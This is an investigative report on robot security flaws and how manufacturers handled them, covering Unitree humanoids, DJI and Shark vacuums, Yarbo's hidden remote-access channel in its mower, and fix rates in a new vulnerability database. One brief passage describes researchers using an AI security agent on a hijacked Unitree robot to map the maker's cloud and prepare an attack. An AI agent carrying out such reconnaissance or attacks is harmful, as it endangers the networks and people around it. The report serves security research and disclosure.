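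The traffic measurements are good evidence that a lot of data left the robot, but the contents of that data are less certain. Mayoral-Vilches lists audio, visual, spatial and motor data, whereas IEEE Spectrum writes more cautiously that the transmissions could include sound, images and maps. Many manufacturers collect battery levels and motor temperatures for maintenance, and few owners would mind that, but they would be more likely to object to video of their living rooms. The study also doesn't show who reads the data in China or what they do with it. Alias Robotics earns its money from robot security, so it has an interest in alarming results, but anyone with a G1 and a network monitor can repeat the traffic measurements.

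Mayoral-Vilches credits Unitree with two layers of encryption and an orderly design for the robot's internal services, although fixed keys undermined the encryption. In the study, an AI security agent running on the G1 mapped Unitree's own cloud and prepared an attack. This was meant to show that a hijacked humanoid could be used against the networks around it, as well as for spying.

Unitree did not answer IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Its LinkedIn statement of 29 September mentions "network-related issues", which may refer to the data transfers, but there Unitree neither confirmed nor denied the study's findings. Mayoral-Vilches recommended that owners use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, then added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few private buyers could do.

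### Who buys these robots

Many G1s go to laboratories. OODA Loop's *This Humanoid Robot Is Cheaper Than Rivals* names universities, robotics clubs and start-ups as buyers, attracted by a price of roughly $16,000. Later reports on UniBLEed put the price at $20,000. Nottinghamshire Police in England began testing another Unitree robot, the Go2. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he tried to warn the force before UniPwn came out, but it ignored him.

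Private buyers can also get Unitree's robots. The company's humanoids were on sale through Amazon by February 2026, according to Laflamme, and shops in Britain sell the Go2. There seem to be no public sales figures that separate homes from institutions, so nobody outside the company can say how many households own a Unitree robot.

UniBLEed is therefore mainly evidence about a laboratory robot. Unitree lists the ordinary G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and The Hacker News could not confirm that the flaws affect anything besides the EDU. UniPwn is more relevant to households because it affected the Go2. Laboratories are more likely than households to have IT staff who can isolate a robot, but they are also more likely to keep several robots close together, where a worm would spread most easily.

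Researchers, like universities, buy Unitree robots because they are cheap and available. This partly explains why so many published flaws concern one company. More expensive humanoids that few outsiders have been able to take apart may be no safer.

### What changed in Unitree's handling

The researchers waited about as long in each case. What Unitree did with the time was different.

| | UniPwn | Go2 reports | UniBLEed |
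|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 14 May 2025 | 29 October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Days until publication | 129 | 121 | 88 to 118 |
| Repaired by publication | Nothing confirmed | Non-EDU firmware, according to Unitree | Cloud ownership check |
| Firmware fix | Missing from updates on 7 October 2025 | V1.1.13, three days before publication | 1.5.5.0, reportedly five days after publication |
| Reported bounty | None | None | $5,000 or $6,700 |

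By 2026 Unitree had a working address for reports, staff who reproduced the flaws and a reward for the finder. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the collaboration on UniBLEed close to ideal. This was a large improvement on the previous year, when the company had stopped responding.

The cases themselves may explain part of the difference. A missing check on a server is far easier to repair than a key stored in every robot, and the firmware fix for UniBLEed, which was slower, still missed the publication date. The favourable account of both later cases also comes from one researcher, whom Unitree paid for the second. Unitree might have found Laflamme easier to work with than Makris, who had come to the company after a public dispute over the Go1 and openly wondered whether it was introducing such flaws on purpose.

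Even so, I would be surprised if the cases alone explained the change.

The response centre and bounty programme are changes to the company that aren't tied to any particular flaw, and their timing suggests that publicity prompted them. Unitree posted its LinkedIn statement nine days after UniPwn appeared. By then, IEEE Spectrum had reported the flaw and members of the US Congress had noticed it. The response centre opened 60 days after UniPwn's publication. Laflamme thought the company was trying to rebuild trust with researchers. It also had commercial reasons to do so, as it was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion.

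There is less evidence that Unitree now writes safer software. Both UniPwn and UniBLEed gave attackers control through unchecked input. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another Go2 flaw of the same kind, with a severity of 9.4 and no known attacks. The listed versions, 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, are older than the firmware Unitree sent out in February, so a Go2 that took that update may already be safe from this flaw.

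## DJI Romo and Shark: two cloud permission errors

In the UniBLEed case, Unitree's cloud would give any account holder the key to a G1 without checking that they owned it. A similar omission exposed two families of robot vacuum in 2026, but an attacker did not have to be near the robot to exploit it. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, fixed its Romo vacuum within three weeks of the date it says it found the problem. SharkNinja, the Massachusetts company that makes Shark vacuums, took 141 days from the first report to fix its own.

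### A genuine caller and somebody else's robot

A server that relays commands to robots should make two checks. Authentication confirms that the caller is a real customer or a real robot. Apps usually prove this with a digital token and robots with a digital certificate. Authorisation confirms that the caller is allowed to do what it requests. For a household robot, that depends mostly on who owns it.

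Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, each own the same model of vacuum. When Anna presses "start", her app sends the server her token and her robot's serial number. The server confirms that the token is genuine and passes the command on. If Anna's app sends Ben's serial number instead, her token is still genuine. A properly built server would then check whether Anna's account is linked to Ben's robot and refuse the command because it isn't. A server that skips this check would start Ben's vacuum, or any other whose serial number Anna's app sends.

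An attacker who buys one vacuum gets a token that works on the whole fleet. Anna got hers without stealing a password or breaking any encryption. The company can't solve the problem by cancelling it, because every other customer has a token that is just as powerful.

Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security firm Finite State, called the Shark flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026). DJI and SharkNinja both checked credentials but gave each one too much access. Some earlier robots had weaker protection. The messaging service of the Trifo Ironpie M6, a camera vacuum, lacked proper authentication, according to an account in the vulnerability database Vulners, so an attacker could monitor its traffic without being a customer.

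### DJI: a gamepad and 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and built his own app. When the app logged in with the token for his own robot, about 7,000 robots responded.

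On 10 February 2026, Azdoufal demonstrated this to the reporter Sean Hollister. Within nine minutes, his laptop had listed 6,700 robots in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Each robot sent data every three seconds, including the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and brought the total to more than 10,000 devices.

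Hollister wondered at first whether the AI had made the robots up. He asked a colleague in another country for the serial number of a Romo the colleague had been reviewing. With only that number, Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. A few minutes later, Azdoufal had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to the cameras, microphones and steering of other people's robots. Azdoufal says he had tried those functions earlier with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, the technology chief of a French consulting firm, told The Verge that a read-only version of the app had shown him his own Romo's camera feed before he had paired the robot. A journalist watched the maps and status reports arrive, so the evidence for them is very strong. The evidence for live video from strangers'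 robots depends more on Azdoufal's word, though DJI accepts in its statement that such access was possible.

### What DJI said, and then corrected

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that "the issue was resolved last week". Hollister then watched thousands of robots report to Azdoufal's laptop. By the next morning the app could not reach any of them, including Azdoufal's own.

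In a second statement, DJI said it had found a "backend permission validation issue" in an internal review in late January. It had released a first patch on 8 February, but the patch had not reached all of its service nodes, the parts of the system that share the work. A second patch reached the rest on 10 February. DJI may have believed its first statement at the time. If so, it did not know the state of its own servers, and it learned that the statement was wrong while an outsider could still get in.

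Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw by itself, and the public evidence doesn't settle this. DJI has not published anything from January, and Hollister writes that the company restricted access to the cameras after he and Azdoufal had both contacted it. Accounts of DJI's responsiveness also differ. Lorenz Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Galaxus, says DJI answered within 24 hours, while Azdoufal complains that the company ignored his emails and sent only robotic replies through private messages on X.

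The two sides also argued about encryption. DJI said that the robots had always encrypted their connection to its servers and that data from European Romos was stored on Amazon servers in the United States. Encrypting the connection stops others from reading messages on their way to the server, but it did little for Romo owners here because the server decrypted the messages and delivered them to the wrong customer. Kevin Finisterre, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, added that keeping a server in the United States does not stop DJI's staff in China from reading the data on it.

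DJI called the risk to live video "theoretical" and said that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI's early March post about the flaw, does not mention those exceptions and says the company found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. The two statements could both be true if DJI found a few connections it couldn't explain and no sign of what they were for. DJI has not said whether it told the owners of the robots involved.

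Two problems remained after the second patch. Azdoufal could still watch his own robot's video without entering its security PIN, a smaller danger because it involved only his own machine. The Verge judged the other flaw too serious to describe until DJI had more time. DJI did not immediately promise to fix either. In its March post, DJI says that updates "fully resolve the issue", meaning the permission error, but does not mention the two remaining problems.

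DJI paid for at least one report. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* reports that Azdoufal shared an email promising him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher but did not identify the researcher or the finding, so the payment may have been for the flaw that The Verge withheld.

By March the Romo held three security certifications, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European baseline standard for connected consumer products. DJI did not give their dates, so some may have been issued after the fix. If the Romo already had them in January, all three assessments missed a fault that a customer found by accident. DJI promoted the second Romo's privacy measures when it went on sale in September. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum looks like the lovechild* links those measures to the first model's "hacking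 embarrassment".

### Shark: four months of private notice

The researcher who found the Shark flaw, publishing as tokay0, extracted the certificate from a Shark vacuum he had bought. He found that Amazon's cloud service, which SharkNinja rents to connect its robots, accepted the certificate for messages to and from other customers' machines. SharkNinja had set the permissions too broadly, and Amazon's service applied them as configured.

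An attacker could do more with Shark's flaw than Azdoufal could with DJI's. CyberInsider explains that Shark's robots also ran system commands from the cloud without adequate restrictions. tokay0 used the first robot's certificate to take control of a second vacuum of a different model, drive it around and watch its camera feed. The robots he tested also stored the home's map and an unencrypted copy of the Wi-Fi password.

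The missing ownership check let a stranger's command reach the robot, and the weak restrictions let the robot carry it out. Correcting the cloud permissions is enough to stop the attack, but the restrictions stay weak unless SharkNinja also changes the firmware. The company has not said whether it did. If it didn't, another permission error in the same cloud could expose the robots just as badly.

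Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* gives a timeline of tokay0's disclosure to SharkNinja, which began with his report on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March, the ninth business day, although its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises an acknowledgement within three business days. On 27 April it said the report was under review. On 3 July it promised a completion date by 10 July but did not give one. According to tokay0, the company also played down the flaw's severity.

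He published on 13 July, day 134, but withheld the attack code. Under the customary 90-day deadline, he could have published on 30 May. Rogerson dates SharkNinja's fix to 20 July, day 141. The next day, the company told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability".

SharkNinja fixed the flaw within a week of its publication, after more than four months of private notice. It had been discussing a completion date before publication, so it may have been close to finished. The repair required only narrower permissions in SharkNinja's own Amazon account, not new firmware. Such a change still calls for care, because permissions that are too narrow could stop hundreds of thousands of vacuums from responding to their owners' apps, and a company with many models has to test each of them. But that explains a few weeks of testing much better than it explains four months.

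SharkNinja's policy could have kept the flaw private for even longer. The conditions in the version on the company's Canadian site include allowing a "reasonable amount of time" before publishing and keeping every detail confidential until SharkNinja has confirmed a fix or agreed in writing. An older American version has only the first condition. The newer Canadian version authorises research only if the researcher meets every condition, so someone in tokay0's position who published without a confirmed fix or written permission would lose the company's promise not to take legal action, however long they had waited.

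### What the Shark numbers count

Headlines about the Shark flaw mentioned millions of vacuums, based on figures from tokay0, who watched one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours. He saw 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) gave a response associated with the command feature.

The larger number counts only the Shark devices that were online in that region on that day, whether or not they were vulnerable. The smaller number is an estimate of how many had the feature that runs commands from the cloud. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) presents it as the researcher's interpretation of a response. CyberInsider makes the stronger claim that at least 673,816 devices "appeared vulnerable". A response is decent evidence that a robot had the feature, but tokay0 took control only of robots he owned, so nobody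 has shown that the attack would have worked on every model in the count.

Neither figure is a count of hacked vacuums. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had attacked a Shark customer this way. This would be more reassuring if SharkNinja, like DJI, had said it had searched its server logs.

Nobody outside SharkNinja knows how many robots carried a certificate with excessive permissions. One Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, which suggests that the company introduced the mistake later in production. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes tokay0 as saying that these certificates are even harder to count than the affected devices. An attacker needs only one such certificate, so the number matters less for an owner's safety than it seems to. Even a vacuum with a properly limited certificate could in principle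 receive commands sent with another vacuum's certificate.

A stolen Shark certificate worked only within its own Amazon region. DJI's flaw had no such limit, and Azdoufal showed Hollister that he could get into the servers for the United States, China and the EU. But the Romo was a new product with few units, and the Shark robots that responded outnumbered the Romos in Azdoufal's demonstration by about 100 to one.

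It is fair to object to how tokay0 and Azdoufal got their figures. Under SharkNinja's policy, researchers should stop testing once they have established that a flaw exists, but tokay0 observed strangers' vacuums for a day. Azdoufal collected messages from thousands of homes without their owners' consent. But neither DJI nor SharkNinja published its own count, so without the researchers' figures the public would have had only the companies' descriptions of the scale.

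### The impatient finder did better

Azdoufal broke most of the customs of coordinated disclosure. He posted his discoveries on X as he made them and brought in a journalist while the flaw was still open. Fortune (2026) still says he "responsibly reported" the bug to The Verge. This is partly fair, because The Verge warned DJI, waited to publish until the main hole was closed, and withheld the most serious detail. Under its bounty rules, DJI asks people who report a flaw to keep it confidential until the company has a complete solution. Azdoufal told The Verge that he didn't care about the rules and that following them would probably have left the flaw open for longer.

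By contrast, tokay0 gave SharkNinja 134 days of private notice. The fix came more slowly, and he received no payment because SharkNinja does not run a bug bounty. Anyone deciding how to report a cloud flaw could reasonably conclude from these two cases that contacting a journalist early gets better results.

That conclusion would rest on two very different companies. DJI has run a bounty programme for nearly a decade and says that more than 300 researchers have sent it reports. It also had a strong commercial reason to act quickly, because American officials had largely forced its drones out of the US market over security fears. A company with less at stake might have responded to the same publicity with a lawyer's letter. Early publicity also carries a risk that Romo owners were lucky to escape. While the flaw was open, anyone who owned a Romo and followed Azdoufal's posts could have looked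 for it.

Neither company credited by name the researcher who found its error. In its March post, DJI thanked "two independent security researchers" for reports through its bounty programme, but it is unclear whether Azdoufal, who had trouble getting a reply by email, is one of them. SharkNinja said only that it was aware of the researcher's report.

Owners got little direct information in either case. DJI eventually published an account with a cause and a rough date of discovery, and told customers they did not need to do anything. SharkNinja had posted nothing about the flaw by 16 July, three days after tokay0 published. Its later statements to news sites, including Vacuum Wars on 24 July, give no cause, list of models or date. Nothing in the coverage suggests that either company wrote to the people whose homes had been exposed.

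### A fix that owners cannot see

A cloud fix happens entirely on the manufacturer's servers, so owners have nothing to install and nothing on the robot to check. A firmware update shows up as a new version number on the robot's settings page, but when SharkNinja narrowed its permissions, owners saw no change in their vacuums.

Journalists couldn't see the change either. *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) still described the flaw as open on the afternoon of 20 July, the day SharkNinja fixed it. On 4 December, four and a half months after the repair, Modern Robotics included the flaw in a round-up of that week's security warnings, though it noted that some of the flaws it covered had long been fixed.

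Testing the fix directly means trying to reach a robot from an account that doesn't own it. An ordinary customer who tries this risks intruding into a stranger's home. A tester with two robots and two accounts can do it properly by checking whether the first account can command the second robot, much as tokay0 did. A consumer group or test laboratory could repeat the check cheaply, but only from outside, and would need to do so again after each change to the server. The Romo's first patch reached only some of DJI's nodes, so one successful test may not be enough.

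Until a cloud flaw is fixed, owners can protect themselves only by turning features off. CyberInsider advised Shark owners to install the latest firmware and to consider disconnecting the vacuum from the internet. Of the two, only disconnecting would have helped with this flaw. Malwarebytes also recommended that anyone who didn't need the smart features disconnect the vacuum or switch off remote control. Owners who did either lost functions they had paid for and had no reliable way of knowing when they could safely turn them back on.

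### Missing from the catalogue

Neither flaw seems to have a CVE record. DJI's statements don't give a number for the Romo flaw. In the Shark case, tokay0 asked MITRE for a number after 90 days had passed, and SharkNinja questioned whether the flaw deserved one. CyberInsider and Vacuum Wars reported that the flaw had no number when he published, and later coverage doesn't mention one. The CVE Program's rules cover cloud flaws, and both of these were public, so the rules don't explain the apparent lack of records.

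Part of the reason is that CVE records identify affected software by version. For example, the GCVE (2025) database lists version 3.0.0 of an Ecovacs app as unaffected by one flaw, so owners can compare that number with the one on their phone. A manufacturer's server has no version number that customers can see, and its software may change several times a day.

A public record lets people correct wrong version numbers. In September 2026, CISA told owners of two Eufy vacuums, the Omni C20 and the Omni X10 Pro, to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October, it changed the minimum version to 1.4.6 for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026). An X10 Pro running version 3.0 would have seemed safe under the first advice but needed an update under the second. There was no such record to correct when DJI wrongly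 said it had fixed the Romo, and the public learned of the error because a journalist had been watching.

A manufacturer that has fixed a flaw in its own server also gains nothing by putting it on public record, and the person who found the flaw may already have moved on to other work. Ecovacs is a partial exception. In December 2025 it published a notice about the missing permission check on its camera servers. A notice on a company's own website helps, but the company can edit or remove it.

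There is a reasonable case for leaving repaired server flaws out. The catalogue exists mainly so that people can find and replace vulnerable software, and nobody needs to replace anything after a cloud fix. Large online services correct many small permission errors, and recording each one would make it harder to find the entries that require action.

That argument works less well for a machine with a camera in someone's home. A buyer comparing two vacuums would want to know that one maker had left its robots open to unauthorized access for months. Regulators would need the same history to notice a company that repeats a mistake. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty may not provide it, because that duty depends on active exploitation and on how far the law covers the manufacturer's cloud.

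Owners may also need to act after a cloud fix, because it stops new intrusions but does not recover data already copied. If someone had used the Shark flaw to read a household's Wi-Fi password before 20 July, that password would still have worked on 21 July. Changing it would have been a sensible precaution for owners of the affected models, but SharkNinja's public statement did not suggest it.

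## Yarbo: a remote-access channel built into a robot mower

Yarbo, a Chinese maker of yard robots, made a permission error in its cloud similar to those at DJI and SharkNinja, but its worst problem was a hidden channel it had deliberately built into its robots. Staff could use the channel to log in over the internet with full administrator rights, and every robot had the same administrator password. On 7 May 2026, Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, published evidence that strangers could use the channel too.

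Yarbo is another name for Hanyang Tech, a Shenzhen company that started with a robot snowblower in 2015. It now sells a "core" robot on tank treads that pushes or pulls attachments, including a mower, a leaf blower and a trimmer. The mower weighs about 200 pounds (91 kilograms) and costs about $5,000.

### How the channel worked

A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the home. Yarbo's robots got around this with a relay on the internet, which let support staff reach a robot behind its owner's router. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), owners could not turn this channel off in the settings, and it remained after factory resets and ordinary firmware updates. The robot routinely restored the channel's software at startup. If an owner set a stronger administrator password, the next update changed it back to the default.

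AHA! scored the channel 7.2 out of 10, assuming an attacker would first need an administrator's login. The shared password gave attackers that login for the whole fleet. GCVE's *Hardcoded credentials in Yarbo robot firmware* (2026) scores that flaw 9.8. A third flaw, in Yarbo's messaging system, let an attacker find particular robots to target.

### What Makris demonstrated

Sean Hollister, who had also reported the DJI flaw, tested Makris's claims for The Verge. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes watching Makris take over a robot while it was mowing in upstate New York. Makris steered it with an on-screen joystick while the two men watched through its camera. He could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Four days later, Hollister drove to one of those locations in California and saw a Yarbo in the garden.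 Its owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords were his.

The best-known test took place at the home of another owner, Matt Petach, with his consent. Makris controlled the robot from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away, while Hollister lay on the ground in its path. The blades were off, and the robot drove in reverse so that its treads would reach Hollister first. It climbed onto him and pinned him down before Makris backed it away. Petach joined only by video, so nobody was standing by the emergency stop. Hollister later admitted the test had been less safe than he had thought.

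The New York takeover may have been riskier. That robot was in the middle of a job, Makris and Hollister could see only what its camera showed, and Hollister does not mention asking the owner.

These tests are strong evidence that a stranger could drive the robots and see through their cameras. Makris also says that an attacker could start the blades and remotely release the emergency stop after someone had pressed it. Hollister's report does not describe testing either claim, although Yarbo later accepted Makris's core findings. Some retellings are less careful. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) misidentifies the man under the mower as Makris instead of Hollister. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, treats the danger to the man in the mower's path as harm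 that the flaws directly caused, without considering that he had volunteered.

Sources also differ on the number of affected robots. Makris showed Hollister a map of about 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe and said he was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. Fox News gives a figure of roughly 6,000 from Makris's written report. The 6,000 figure is probably an earlier or narrower count, since it is close to the map's total. The 11,000 figure is a better estimate of the whole fleet, because ZeroPath (2026) says Yarbo reports more than 10,000 users. Both figures include only robots that Makris could identify, and Hollister describes him driving only two of them.

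### Publishing before a fix

Makris first wrote to Yarbo on 12 April and published 25 days later, without waiting for a fix. He had found no security contact. Customer support told him the channel was a deliberate design decision, meant to "provide timely and accurate solutions to mechanical or software concerns", as quoted in SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. Yarbo also assured him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control".

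Yarbo's support staff defended the channel as a feature, so Makris concluded that the company would change only if someone embarrassed it publicly. He was right, but he published while thousands of bladed machines were still open to attack. The danger was brief because Yarbo could block the channel from its own servers, and it said the next day that it had done so. Owners would have been exposed for much longer if the only fix had been new firmware, so this case is weak support for publishing other robot flaws early.

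### Yarbo changes its position

In a statement on 8 May signed by co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann, Yarbo (2026) called the core findings accurate and apologised. The company said it had temporarily disabled the remote channel and reset the administrator passwords. It planned to restore the channel for authorised staff, who would need the owner's approval, and to gradually introduce logging of their sessions. Hollister (2026) pointed out in *Here is Yarbo’s promise to fix the robot mower* that Yarbo had previously claimed, falsely, that only its employees could use the channel.

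When asked why owners could not refuse the channel, Yarbo's spokespeople said on 9 May that removing it would slow down help with safety, connectivity and service problems. But two days later, Kohlmann promised that there would be no remote channel unless the owner chose to install one (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*).

Yarbo has since published two undated progress reports. The first covers the old passwords and the relay (Yarbo, 2026), and the second covers the connection between the robots, the app and the cloud.

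| Promise | Date | What Yarbo has reported since |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the old channel | 8 May | Shared logins revoked and server connections disabled |
| Give each robot its own administrator password | 11 May | Old password retired, but no statement that each new one is unique |
| Limit each login to its owner's robots | 8 May | Done, with firmware 3.13.11 and app 3.18.6 |
| Require the owner's approval for remote diagnosis, with a first phase within a week | 8 May | Nothing |
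| Install the channel only if the owner chooses it | 11 May | Nothing |
| Open a security contact | 8 May | Done, with a disclosure policy dated 9 May |

Yarbo has therefore reported progress on most of the technical repairs but not on the owner's right to refuse remote access. Its second report says it has implemented "the key security improvements", which suggests it considers the work largely finished. The old channel may well be gone, but owners can't tell from these reports whether a new one will replace it or whether they will have a choice.

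All of this comes from Yarbo itself. As of 8 May, Makris had not checked the changes, and three days later Kohlmann said that he might be able to check them. Makris has since sent the company further findings privately, so the two sides are at least cooperating.

### The June CVE records

A second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec, reported two related flaws that CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) made public on 11 June. Every copy of Yarbo's phone app contained the same login for the company's message servers, and the servers did not check whether a user owned the robot. CISA scored the flaws 9.8 and 8.1 out of 10 for severity, respectively, and knew of no attacks using either one.

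CISA passed on Yarbo's advice to install app version 3.17.4 or later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) explains that this could not fix the vulnerability by itself, because the servers still had to check who owned each robot. In June, CISA still said the check would arrive with Yarbo's "May 2026 update". Yarbo's second progress report ties the check to app version 3.18.6, so owners should treat 3.18.6 as the minimum.

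Unlike the DJI and Shark errors, this cloud flaw has a CVE record. CISA had no version number to cite, so it listed every version of Yarbo's cloud service as affected. Owners cannot tell from such an entry when the service became safe.

### When remote access is acceptable

Yarbo has a reasonable case for keeping some form of remote access. Few owners could ship a 91-kilogram robot to a repair centre, and some faults appear only on the owner's own network. In a reply to Yarbo's forum post of the 8 May statement, one customer describes a college's Yarbo that keeps losing its internet connection. Support told the customer a year earlier that it knew the cause and would fix it in the next update, but the fault remains. An engineer might need to log in to study a problem like this. But the hidden channel presumably existed throughout that year, so remote access alone was not enough to get the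 fault fixed.

Consent is the most important condition, and the robot itself should enforce it. Under the 8 May plan, owners would have had to trust Yarbo's staff and servers to ask before connecting. Kohlmann's later proposal is better. An owner would first send support a log file. If that was not enough, the owner could start a script, kept inactive on the robot until then, to open a temporary, single-use connection.

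The login for that connection should work on one robot and expire when the session ends, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. Yarbo has also promised to record who connected, when, why and for which repair job, and to show customers a history of access. Customers need that history because a log only Yarbo's staff can read would not help an owner who suspects the staff.

An off switch for remote access is useful only if it stays off after an update. On a machine with blades, permission to read fault logs should also be separate from permission to move the robot or its blades. An engineer investigating a network fault does not need to drive the robot. If a repair requires movement, someone should be standing beside the robot.

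### What counts as a patch

Yarbo's first measures were quick. Disabling the relay protected every robot at once, but Yarbo could switch it back on. Replacing the shared password locked out anyone who knew the old one but left the hidden channel in place.

AHA! sets a higher standard by calling on Yarbo to remove the hidden service, document how it verifies who is connecting through any remaining access, and make sure that updates and factory resets remove the old components. The last requirement matters because a factory reset usually reinstalls software from a copy stored on the robot. If that copy is old, an owner who resets the robot before selling it could restore both the channel and the shared password. Yarbo has not said whether it replaced the stored copy.

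The company says it designed the self-restoring files to protect important software from accidental deletion, not to provide remote access. That is plausible, and many devices repair their own software this way. But the same feature restored the channel when owners tried to remove it. In its 8 May statement, Yarbo said it was reviewing which files the robot should keep protecting.

A convincing test would be to update a robot, reset it, update it again and then check whether anything still opens a connection to the relay. Owners can do part of this test by watching their router's list of connections. They can't easily look inside the robot, because Yarbo isn't sharing the new administrator passwords. Hollister supports locking the robots down but notes that it makes the company's promise harder to check.

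Like SharkNinja's newer policy, Yarbo's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* withholds legal protection from any outside researcher who publishes an unpatched flaw without written approval. It also prohibits taking a robot apart and sets no deadline for fixing flaws.

Yarbo's updates install automatically, but a robot used only to clear snow might have been in storage since before May and would not get them until winter.

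### From security flaw to safety defect

Petach compared the robot to a chainsaw without a hand guard, and the emergency stop shows why that comparison fits. Once someone presses the stop, the machine should stay still until a person beside it releases it. If a remote command can release the stop, as Makris says, then the security flaw is also a defect in a safety device, because the stop is only as dependable as the robot's password, which thousands of robots shared.

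A mechanical defect such as a missing guard injures people at a fairly steady rate, which investigators can estimate from accident reports. But a hijacking depends on someone choosing to do it, and one person could hijack many robots on the same day. The lack of reported injuries from hijacked Yarbos is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a missing guard.

A recall can let owners keep their machines. American consumer recalls can offer a repair, a replacement or a refund. In 2015, after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. Remote updates can fix ordinary safety faults too. Yarbo's *Hotfix Update* combined security fixes with a correction for robots that could drive into areas their owners had marked as off limits.

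Refunding every Yarbo owner would be hard to justify if the updates work, and harder still for a bigger manufacturer. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers. Some allowed remote control of a mower, and attackers could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts.

A formal recall with a software repair would suit the Yarbo case better. When the flaws became public, owners should have received a direct warning to switch off their robots until the company had closed the channel. The recall would then have required Yarbo to contact every owner it could find and report to a regulator how many machines it had repaired. The only figure Yarbo has given came from Kohlmann, who said on 11 May that new firmware had reached the first 1,000 machines.

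The main objection is that recall systems deal mostly with products that hurt people in normal use, not products that a criminal might misuse. Newer EU machinery and liability laws partly close that gap. Recalling a product for every software flaw would also be a mistake, since owners would soon ignore the notices. A sensible threshold for a recall would be a flaw that lets someone remotely cause dangerous movement that a person beside the machine cannot reliably stop.

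By that test, a software update is enough if Yarbo can change the firmware so that only a person at the robot can release the emergency stop. Otherwise, the robots need new hardware. Yarbo does not mention the emergency stop in its 8 May statement or its two progress reports.

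## How many robot flaws get fixed, and what AI bug-finding changes

Ecovacs, Unitree, DJI, SharkNinja and Yarbo all repaired at least some of their flaws, but most acted under public pressure, so they are a poor guide to how often robot flaws get fixed. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, opened a database with broader coverage on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics reports that 127 of the database's 255 robot-specific records (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

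### What the database counts

The database covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis assessed 1,134 records, using data up to 16 November. That is a large collection for this field. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) reported that no vulnerability database at the time held more than a few dozen robot entries.

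The security firm VicOne helped build the new one. VicOne calls the Community "vendor-neutral", but the group's own profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as the organisers. VicOne sells robot security, so it stands to gain if robots look unsafe.

The only selection rule Modern Robotics mentions is public disclosure, which leaves out flaws that companies found and fixed quietly and flaws that finders never published. It also favours robots that researchers can afford. Modern Robotics gives no separate figure for household robots, so the fix rate for vacuums and mowers could be higher or lower than 49.8%.

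Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 weaknesses (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware. An attacker on a network could exploit 167 of the 255 robot flaws (65.5%) without a login or any action from the user.

The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety. It stresses that this is its own analysis, not a list of proven attacks. CVSS scores don't account for injury, so someone has to judge that risk separately. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security company IOActive, describes an alternative scoring system that includes safety and that the company helped develop in 2018.

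### Why "no confirmed fix" does not mean "unfixed"

A manufacturer may have fixed a flaw without anyone adding the fix to the record. According to the 2019 paper, the CVE list did not hold fix information, which other databases, such as the NVD, added later. That step often fails, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a finding that 93.4% of newly submitted CVE records went unanalysed for months during the NVD's 2024 backlog.

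Some records are much clearer, such as GCVE's entry for the Ecovacs Bluetooth flaw, which lists a vendor fix and a version number for the GOAT G1 mower. UniBLEed is harder to classify because no outsider has publicly tested Unitree's reported firmware fix, so it remains unconfirmed. Cloud repairs are even harder to confirm.

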